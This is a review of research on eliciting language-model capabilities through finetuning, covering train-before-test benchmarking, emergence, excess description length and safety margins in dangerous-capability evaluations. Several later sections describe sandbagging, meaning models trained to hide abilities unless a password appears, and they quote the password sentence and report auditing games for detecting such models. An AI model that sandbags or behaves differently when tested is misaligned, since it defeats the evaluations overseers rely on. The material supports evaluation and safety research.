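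Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice training on the test task. It differs from training on the test data, where the model sees the actual questions. Some developers do it openly. The teams behind Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions and responses in their pretraining data, and the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they propose giving every model the same large amount of practice before the test, because outsiders can rarely tell how much a model has already had. This approach is now known as train-before-test.

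### Newer models and older ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had no separate instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report the practices above, by fitting

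accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

C is the amount of compute used in pretraining, and c is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same pretraining compute.

When the models were tested directly, the newer ones' lead over the older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then finetuned all the weights of every model for three epochs, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the two groups were within about half a point of each other on both tests, because the older models had gained much more. On MMLU, the finetuning changed a model's rank by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

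The newer models' lead could have disappeared because the learning rate happened to suit the older models. To check, the researchers tried five rates on the multiple-choice data and let only the newer models use their best one. The newer models only went from half a point behind on MMLU to half a point ahead, so an unsuitable rate doesn't explain the lost lead.

The method also depends on the shared training being long enough to make earlier practice irrelevant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by finetuning some of the older models and comparing them with untouched copies. The finetuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the leads of the newer models. Giving both groups the shared training then cut each lead to 0.6 points, so it can remove a lead that comes only from practice. The experiment can't show that it would preserve a lead that comes from ability,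 since the two groups started identical. But accuracy still rose strongly with pretraining compute after the shared training, so the training doesn't make all models equal.

Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions. ARC and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, usually score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability. With that method, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options by letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probability of the answer text shrank their lead from about 7 points to less than one. If newer models had simply memorised MMLU's questions and answers, changing the format should have mattered less.

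The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the finetuning questions had four. On a four-option version of MMLU Pro, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The finetuning data may therefore need to closely match the test's format.

### Emergence at smaller scales

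On some tasks, models score near chance up to a certain scale and then improve sharply, a pattern called emergence. The older models in this study rose above chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 410M. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 per cent of the variation before this training and 95 per cent after it. A sudden jump in scores measured without such training is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in what models can learn to do.

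In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same shift to make forecasts. They finetuned checkpoints of a language model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of task data. With more data, even weaker checkpoints rose above chance. They described this with the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + b,

where D is the number of finetuning examples, E(D) is the pretraining loss at which models start to beat chance, and k, a and b are fitted constants. Reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning.

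The forecasts came close to the points at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to beat chance on four benchmarks. They required checkpoints trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks. Snell and colleagues could not say whether finetuning brings out an ability the model already has or helps to create it.

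### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

A model that does well on one benchmark after finetuning might not do well on others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this on 61 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Yi, Pythia and GPT-2 families, with up to about 14 billion weights each. It used 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, on subjects including grammar, commonsense reasoning, science, medicine and mathematics.

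For each model and benchmark, they trained a rank-8 LoRA for five epochs at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which gave 1,464 finetuned models. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks. A tau below 1 here means that two benchmarks rank the models differently under the same protocol, whereas the satellite-model comparisons measured differences between protocols.

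| Measure | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs in opposite orders | 24% | 12% |
| Average tau between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores explained by one component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement on how models rank improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders before finetuning and 220 after. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions for which the model has to write the answers, went from an outlier to a fairly typical benchmark.

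Random error in the scores doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues treated models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Putting five examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training, raised the original average only from 0.52 to 0.61.

The last row of the table comes from principal component analysis, which here finds the one number per model that best accounts for its scores on all the benchmarks. After finetuning, this number explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores. Models with more pretraining compute tended to have a higher number.

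This suggests that much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average tau among models of similar size.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

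Agreement between benchmarks improved in every group but was lower than for the full collection. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks still ranked about 36 per cent of model pairs in opposite orders on average, down from about 40 per cent. Someone choosing between models of that size can't assume that the best one on a single benchmark will also be best on another.

The results by model family fit the same explanation. Average tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88 for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the Yi models, which all had similar amounts of pretraining compute.

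### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

Benchmarks can agree with each other even when some models haven't reached their best scores. For example, the shared learning rates might suit model X but leave model Y 6 points below its best score on every task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, shared rates | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Y, shared rates | 77 | 68 | 57 |
| Y, best rate | 83 | 74 | 63 |

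With the shared rates, X ranks first on all three tasks. If 80, 70 and 60 are also X's best possible scores, then all three tasks give the same wrong order. A bias that affects a model in the same way on every task doesn't reduce agreement between tasks, and can increase it.

The highest learning rate that Zhang and colleagues tried was only five times the lowest, and all of their rates may have been too low. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five rates for full finetuning, and only the smallest model gained from a rate above 0.00002. Thinking Machines, using the same α of 32 as Zhang and colleagues, found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full finetuning does. Together, these results would put the best LoRA rate for many models near 0.0002, four times the highest rate that Zhang and colleagues tried.

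This estimate is rough because five epochs on a large dataset provide many steps, which can partly make up for a low learning rate. Benchmarks with only about a thousand training examples provide far fewer steps. One could check the estimate by counting how often 0.00005, the highest rate in the grid, gave the best validation score.

The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result. The researchers started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that require written answers, because these take a lot of compute and are too hard for small models. They dropped another five because more than 20 per cent of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve on them after finetuning. Those models may have been unable to learn the tasks, or the three learning rates may not have suited them. Either way, leaving out these five benchmarks probably made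 train-before-test look more consistent.

The sixth exclusion, Paws-EN, probably had the opposite effect. Under direct evaluation, its ranking was negatively correlated with those from 23 of the 24 benchmarks they kept. Including it would have lowered the average agreement for direct evaluation and perhaps made the improvement look larger.

### Predicting finetuned results from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that finetuning did not create the consistent rankings. Before finetuning the models, they measured each one's perplexity on Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv texts from 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have seen in pretraining. For base models, the perplexity rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after finetuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Measuring perplexity involves no learning rate, so a poor choice of learning rates can't have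 produced both rankings.

For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51. This lower agreement is not surprising, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The analysis leaves out the Gemma models because the software did not measure their perplexity reliably.

The result for base models makes it unlikely that the overall ranking is an artefact of finetuning. It is weaker evidence about the order of models of similar size, because larger models usually have both better perplexity and better finetuned scores. The two rankings can therefore agree broadly even if finetuning puts many models of the same size in the wrong order. Perplexity rankings also can't show how far each model's finetuned score is from the best score it could reach.

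*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 variants of a language model, all with 1 billion weights. The researchers made the variants by continuing the model's pretraining with different data, learning rates and training objectives. They then finetuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked how often indicators measured before finetuning correctly predicted which of two variants would do better afterwards, where guessing would be right half the time.

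| Indicator | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Retrieved-document questions with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, partly because some variants had learned to fill in missing spans of text instead of predicting the next word. This training worsened their ordinary perplexity but often improved their scores after finetuning. One such variant scored about 75 on the commonsense tasks, compared with about 70 for a next-word model with much better perplexity. Zhang and colleagues tested only models that learn to predict the next word, so perplexity is probably less misleading for those models. But the tau of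 0.78 they found was for base models of very different sizes, so it doesn't show that perplexity can rank models of equal size.

The other indicators are more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing between two similar models. Even the classifier was right only about half the time for the fifth of pairs that differed least after finetuning, compared with about 90 per cent of the time for the fifth that differed most. A shortlist of its top seven or eight models was enough to include the best one.

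### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute training data can change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) finetuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

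In March 2026, they proposed an alternative based on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format.
2. It practises on the test questions without seeing their answers. For each question it writes 32 responses, and training rewards those that give the most common answer.

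Wang and Heckel then tested the model on the same questions. With this method, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Using a different problem in the first stage changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point. Training on the test questions might inflate the scores, so they also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly equal. For one small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while train-before-test with ordinary finetuning took 32 times as long.

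They used the method to re-examine claims that further training improves mathematical reasoning. In published results, finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by 27 points on average. When all the models received the same two-stage training before the test, that lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

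Part of this change may come from differences in testing, because the original scores came from other papers. A base Llama model went from a published 0.6 per cent on MATH500 to 40.5 per cent after practice, while its finetuned version fell from 50.0 to 46.3 per cent. A different prompt or limit on answer length could explain some of both the gain and the loss.

Rewarding the most common answer can also make a model worse. If the model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, training will usually reinforce the wrong one. On a set of clinical cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses, with an accuracy of 25 per cent. The method is also poorly suited to writing code, where agreement between answers doesn't reliably show that they are correct.

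The method also does not remove the problem of shared settings, because all the models were trained with the same learning rates on each mathematics benchmark used to compare rankings.

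## Whether finetuning reveals a capability or teaches it

A model can score higher after finetuning because the training brought out an ability it already had or because the training taught it a new one. Snell and colleagues could not tell which had happened in their experiments. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two are hard to distinguish because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with a handful of examples, whereas teaching a new one takes more data.

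### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. The model possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit the capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know that prompt.

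This definition covers what people can get from a model by prompting alone. It leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little finetuning would, although anyone who can download the weights could do that finetuning. Under this definition, a model might lack a capability that it would show after training on a single example.

### Models with a password

To test whether finetuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. They then finetuned each model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned. If a model scores 10 per cent without the password, 50 with it and 46 without it after finetuning,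 then finetuning has recovered 90 per cent of the hidden performance.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. The main experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B |
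| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B |

The finetuning demonstrations were GPT-4's answers for code and mathematics, reference explanations for the code errors, and the correct options for MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, finetuning and testing, and averaged the results over three seeds.

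On the three tasks that require longer answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise. But they also used a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for MMLU, a tenth of the rate for the other tasks, which may have contributed to the difference.

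When the researchers trained on k demonstrations, with k below 256, they tried 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes over the data, so a model given a single demonstration saw it at least 256 times. An evaluator who made only three passes over that demonstration might have recovered much less performance and concluded that the model lacked the ability. The researchers chose the number of passes by average test score, which inflates the results a little, but choosing among three options is unlikely to explain a recovery from the weak model's level to nearly the strong one's.

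Finetuning on one subject also unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, the model did about as well as after 512 from all branches. This worked even when each branch had a different password. For a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject.

### When the demonstrations are poor or missing

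The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password. Adding more of these answers didn't close the gap.

On the task of explaining code errors, even good demonstrations left a large gap. The locked model had learned its strong answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which did better than one finetuned on the reference explanations. When the researchers used that stronger model's answers as demonstrations, performance came very close to the ceiling. The locked model already had the ability, but the reference explanations were hard for it to imitate. An evaluator in a real test would have only those explanations and would underestimate the model. Redwood Research's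 *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a similar concern, that a model might do better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating people.

If evaluators can recognise good answers but have none to show the model, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code errors. It worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, because the model rarely found a correct solution that training could reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered almost nothing. Reinforcement learning was much more effective after brief finetuning on answers from a somewhat better model.

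These locks may be easier to remove than natural obstacles, because the researchers added them by finetuning, which often changes a model only superficially. To check this, they trained small models of 18 million weights from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still not many. The researchers also finetuned locked models on the weaker model's answers, which don't demonstrate the hidden ability. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may come from training disturbing the lock, but good demonstrations raised scores much more.

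Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the models specifically to do well on each task when given the password, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. They consider their results more informative about deliberate hiding than about ordinary elicitation failures.

### Finding the models that hide an ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could pick out locked models. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models for a second team of evaluators to examine. Two of the five underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, about ten times the size of the models in the 2024 study.

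The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by prompting them, reading their answers and probing their internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to finetune, it got two right.

Finetuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. Finetuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But finetuning also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a large gain from one example doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. A harmless model may have improved because the example clarified what the task required.

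Finetuning a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tasks where it was. The models already did well on the training tasks, so the demonstrations probably changed them little. In the earlier study by Greenblatt and colleagues, finetuning on one subject did improve performance on others, but those models were locked on the training subjects too.

Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model intended to be harder to unlock. The researchers locked it with a password, then trained both its answers and its internal representations to differ when the password is absent.

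### How much information the training adds

Donoway and colleagues propose to distinguish revealing a capability from teaching it by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training data. They start from the model's loss, which is −log₂ p bits when the model gives the correct answer a probability p. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and about 0.1 bits when p is 93 per cent.

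Imagine that the model sees the training examples one at a time. For each example, record the loss before the model trains on it. Let ℓᵢ be this loss for example i, n the number of examples, and L the finished model's average loss on new test examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

The sum is the number of bits needed to encode all the training answers using the model's predictions as it learns. The last term is the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference, the EDL, is the information the model has absorbed and can use on new questions. If the training labels are random, the model can't learn anything that helps on the test, so the EDL is about zero on average.

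Two hypothetical models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit, and both can reach a loss of 0.1 bits. Model A has already learned the relevant rule and needs only one example to start applying it. Model B has to learn the rule, and its loss falls by the same small amount with each of the first 1,000 examples.

| Training examples | A: total EDL | A: per example | B: total EDL | B: per example |
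|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 bits | 0.09 | 0.05 bits | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.9 bits | 0.009 | 4.5 bits | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 bits | 0.0009 | 450 bits | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 bits | 0.00009 | 450 bits | 0.045 |

With 1,000 examples, the two models match each other in accuracy both before and after training, but B has absorbed 500 times as much information as A. A's EDL per example falls from the start because every example after the first is redundant, while B's rises until it has learned the rule and then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose that the first pattern indicates training has elicited an ability, and the second that training has taught one.

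A single example can be enough to elicit a capability because it may show the model which of several familiar tasks the evaluator wants it to do. The desired answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already give any of these answers only needs to learn which kind is wanted.

In practice, the patterns can be harder to interpret because a model often has to learn an answer format as well as a skill. Learning the format can make the EDL per example fall early even if the skill is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

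The EDL also depends on the training settings. If the learning rate were so low that model A needed hundreds of examples to switch to the right rule, its results would resemble B's. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training method fixed in comparisons, but an evaluator should tune the learning rate for each model before treating a high EDL as a sign that finetuning taught the capability.

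Donoway and colleagues also summarise a companion paper's experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In the most informative one, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand changed the results from the teaching pattern to the eliciting pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

In the same experiments, small adapters such as LoRA began to do worse than full finetuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight when the training elicited an ability, and above about 1 bit when it taught one. The second figure is roughly consistent with the estimate of 2 bits per weight that Thinking Machines used. Eliciting an ability may take very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of a performance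 gap.

### One constant vector per layer

Another way to find out what finetuning adds is to restrict it so severely that it can add very little. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained a single vector for each layer of a language model and left all the original weights unchanged. If h(x) is the output of a layer for input x, the new output is

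h(x) + b,

where b is the same for every input. They call this a shift adapter. Because b doesn't depend on the question, the original model has to do all the work of answering different questions differently.

The comparison of this method with LoRA and full finetuning covered 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. The 17 tasks included commonsense and science questions, law, medicine, mathematics and text classification. The middle column gives the number of trained weights for one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

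| Method | Trained weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 62.0% |
| Shift adapter | 43,008 | 74.6% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.2 million | 74.5% |
| Full finetuning | All | 71.8% |

The shift adapter matched LoRA with about 1/200 as many trained weights. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its average score by only 0.3 points. Both results suggest that these tasks needed little new information.

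Full finetuning may have scored low because it was poorly tuned. A single badly chosen learning rate can't explain the result, since Gröger and colleagues tried six, from 0.0000003 to 0.0001, and chose one for each model and task on validation data. But every run had 500 steps, the same as for LoRA, which is only 2,000 examples at their default batch size of four. Full finetuning might have caught up in a longer run.

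The number format may also have lowered full finetuning's score. Gröger and colleagues trained in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so if the program stored the weights themselves in this format, a change of 0.00001 to a weight of that size would be rounded away. The 71.8 per cent is therefore a lower bound on what full finetuning can achieve here, and only weak evidence that it is the worse method.

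The match between the shift adapter and LoRA is more informative, because it suggests that most of the gain on these tasks required no new way of processing the questions. Some of the gain may come from learning which answers the test accepts. About a third of the average improvement comes from two tasks that ask for the topic of an article, and a model may recognise the topic without knowing which label the test uses. On one of these tasks, DBpedia, accuracy rose from 51.1 to 98.5 per cent. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it rose only from 20.5 to 27.7 per cent.

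Gröger and colleagues also split the effect of each ordinary LoRA adapter into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varied with the input. The average alone kept 85 per cent of the gain in accuracy, and the remainder alone kept 61 per cent, so LoRA doesn't depend entirely on the average.

A shift adapter helps only after enough pretraining, and the amount needed depends on the task. Gröger and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 per cent. On the science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

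In another test, the model had to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, LoRA produced at least 40 of them and the shift adapter at most eight. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter had nearly caught up. LoRA was therefore probably teaching the model an ability it did not yet have at the earlier checkpoint. A large gap between LoRA and a shift adapter, when both are well tuned, could be a sign that LoRA is teaching a capability rather than revealing it.

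### Why arbitrary rules are different

The ability to do some tasks can't be latent in a pretrained model, because the answers are arbitrary. Gröger and colleagues made up a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. The model had to answer with the word assigned to the first letter of the input. It couldn't have learned from pretraining that, for example, B goes with "river".

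After shift adapters were trained on eight examples covering eight of the 26 letters, the models gave the right word for 28 per cent of new inputs that began with those letters and 0.1 per cent of inputs that began with the other 18. With LoRA, the corresponding figures were 48 and 0 per cent.

The outcome was different for behaviours the models already had some grasp of. Some tasks required answers in a certain style, such as French or pirate talk, and others required simple operations, such as repeating the last word of the input. On new inputs, eight examples gave 59 per cent of the gain from 80 examples for the style tasks and 68 per cent for the simple operations. The examples only have to show that the answer should be in French, because the model already knows French, but the model can't learn a table entry that the examples don't contain.

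A constant vector can nevertheless store new facts. With larger tables, the shift adapters learned up to about 200 entries. They got 216 of 300 right, but only 115 of 500. A rank-1 LoRA learned 95 per cent of the 500. So a shift adapter's success doesn't prove that the model already knew the answers. A better test is whether the adapter succeeds on questions whose answers can't be worked out from the training examples alone.

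Looking up a word in a table takes an ability the pretrained model already has and facts it has to learn. Gröger and colleagues separated the two. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get a vector for the lookup operation, then trained a second vector to hold the entries of one new table. With only the operation vector, the model produced a made-up entry 98 per cent of the time. With only the entry vector, it produced ordinary text. With both, it produced words from the table. Many real tasks probably also combine existing abilities with new facts. For example, a model finetuned to answer questions about a company's products can already read questions and write answers, but it has to be taught the prices.

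### Does one format set a limit for the others?

A model may fail to show an ability it clearly has if the evaluator finetunes it in the wrong format. Chapman (2024), in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, argued that a model's score after finetuning in one format is not a useful upper bound on its performance in another. The paper's evidence was from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, playing chess.

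Chapman gave the model the moves of a chess game so far and asked for the next one. The moves appeared either in a single block of standard notation or as alternating messages from the user and the model. Chapman also varied the wording of the instructions. Before finetuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5 per cent with the best prompts to just over 25 per cent with the worst.

Finetuning removed most of the differences between the wordings, but not those between the two formats. Models finetuned on the single block made fewer illegal moves and usually agreed with one another, while those finetuned on separate messages did neither. GPT-3.5 Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, made illegal moves at most 0.25 per cent of the time without finetuning, less often than even the best finetuned model. Chapman concluded that many people trying different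 formats could together elicit much more of a model's capability than one evaluator who finetunes it in a single format.

A commenter objected that the post's conclusion was too broad. They argued that more finetuning might have closed the gap, and that chess might be a special case, since GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in exactly the standard notation. They also asked whether training on expert moves would have helped. Chapman had used best-of-N finetuning, which trains a model on the best of several answers. If the model generates those answers itself, it has worse moves to learn from in a format where it plays badly. Reinforcement learning on the locked mathematics models had the same problem.

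An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues supports the reply. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with ordinary notation, but badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few correct examples in the second format restored good performance there, although the model had seen no such examples during that training. Good demonstrations can therefore easily overcome a difference in format. But the experiment used a different model, whose weakness had been trained in deliberately, so it doesn't show that the chess gap would have closed.

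Chapman's result still shows that evaluators have to search over formats as well as learning rates and the number of passes. Before treating a finetuned score as close to the maximum, an evaluator would need to finetune the model in several formats, including those most common in its pretraining data, and find that none gives a much higher score.

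## Finetuning in evaluations of dangerous capabilities

AI developers use test scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer won't release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It can't test that directly, so it asks the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols and sets a threshold of 50 per cent. The model scores 38, and the developer releases it. Redwood Research describes four steps in an evaluation of this kind:

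1. Choose a measure of the risk, here the help that a novice could get.
2. Choose a proxy task to stand in for it.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to the risk.

The finetuning protocol affects step 3. The score of 38 is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but the release decision requires an upper bound, because it rests on the assumption that nobody who obtains the model could raise its score above 50. The other steps can fail too. For example, a model's ability to spot mistakes on paper may be a poor guide to how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

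How much a low score should reassure the developer depends on how often its protocol would reveal the ability if the model had it. Say the developer thinks beforehand that there is a 30 per cent chance that the model could pass the threshold with good elicitation. Let d be the probability that the protocol gets such a model past the threshold, and assume that a model without the ability never passes. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is

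0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7].

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and finetuning then fails to elicit it. Let d be the probability that finetuning would elicit the capability if the model had it. If d is 0.9, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 4 per cent. If d is 0.4, it falls only to 20 per cent, so the developer has learned little. Researchers can use password-locked models to estimate d, but only for capabilities they have deliberately hidden.

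### How large a safety margin needs to be

A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation by releasing a model only if

measured score + safety margin < threshold.

The margin has to cover the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance better elicitation would obtain. In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate this gap for GPT-4. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website, which a model had to do by running commands on a computer.

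| GPT-4 version and software around it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Before post-training, simple software | 5% (±2) |
| After OpenAI's post-training, simple software | 30% (±6) |
| After OpenAI's post-training, METR's best software | 38% (±6) |

After pretraining, OpenAI trained the model further, partly to make it follow instructions. This post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. They included better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step.

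If the last two results had independent errors, the 95 per cent interval for the 8-point gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, though the true interval may be narrower because both systems attempted the same tasks. An evaluator who used 8 points as the margin for a model that has already had good post-training could therefore be setting it too low. In the example with a score of 38 and a threshold of 50, a margin of 8 points would permit release and a margin of 16 would not.

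METR's figure may also be too low. METR could finetune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on example answers but not reinforcement learning. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. Poor elicitation can lower scores. For example, two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest software with the same model.

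### When elicitation bounds the risk

Redwood Research distinguishes two questions that evaluators often answer with the same techniques. One is how much a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building software around it or finetuning it. The other is whether the model might do something dangerous in use that it didn't do in testing, for instance because it was sandbagging.

For the question about people, the developer hires a red team to play the attackers. The result bounds the risk if the red team is at least as capable as the people the developer fears. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try such a thing. The developer can make this comparison by estimating each side's labour and expertise, without a theory of how finetuning works.

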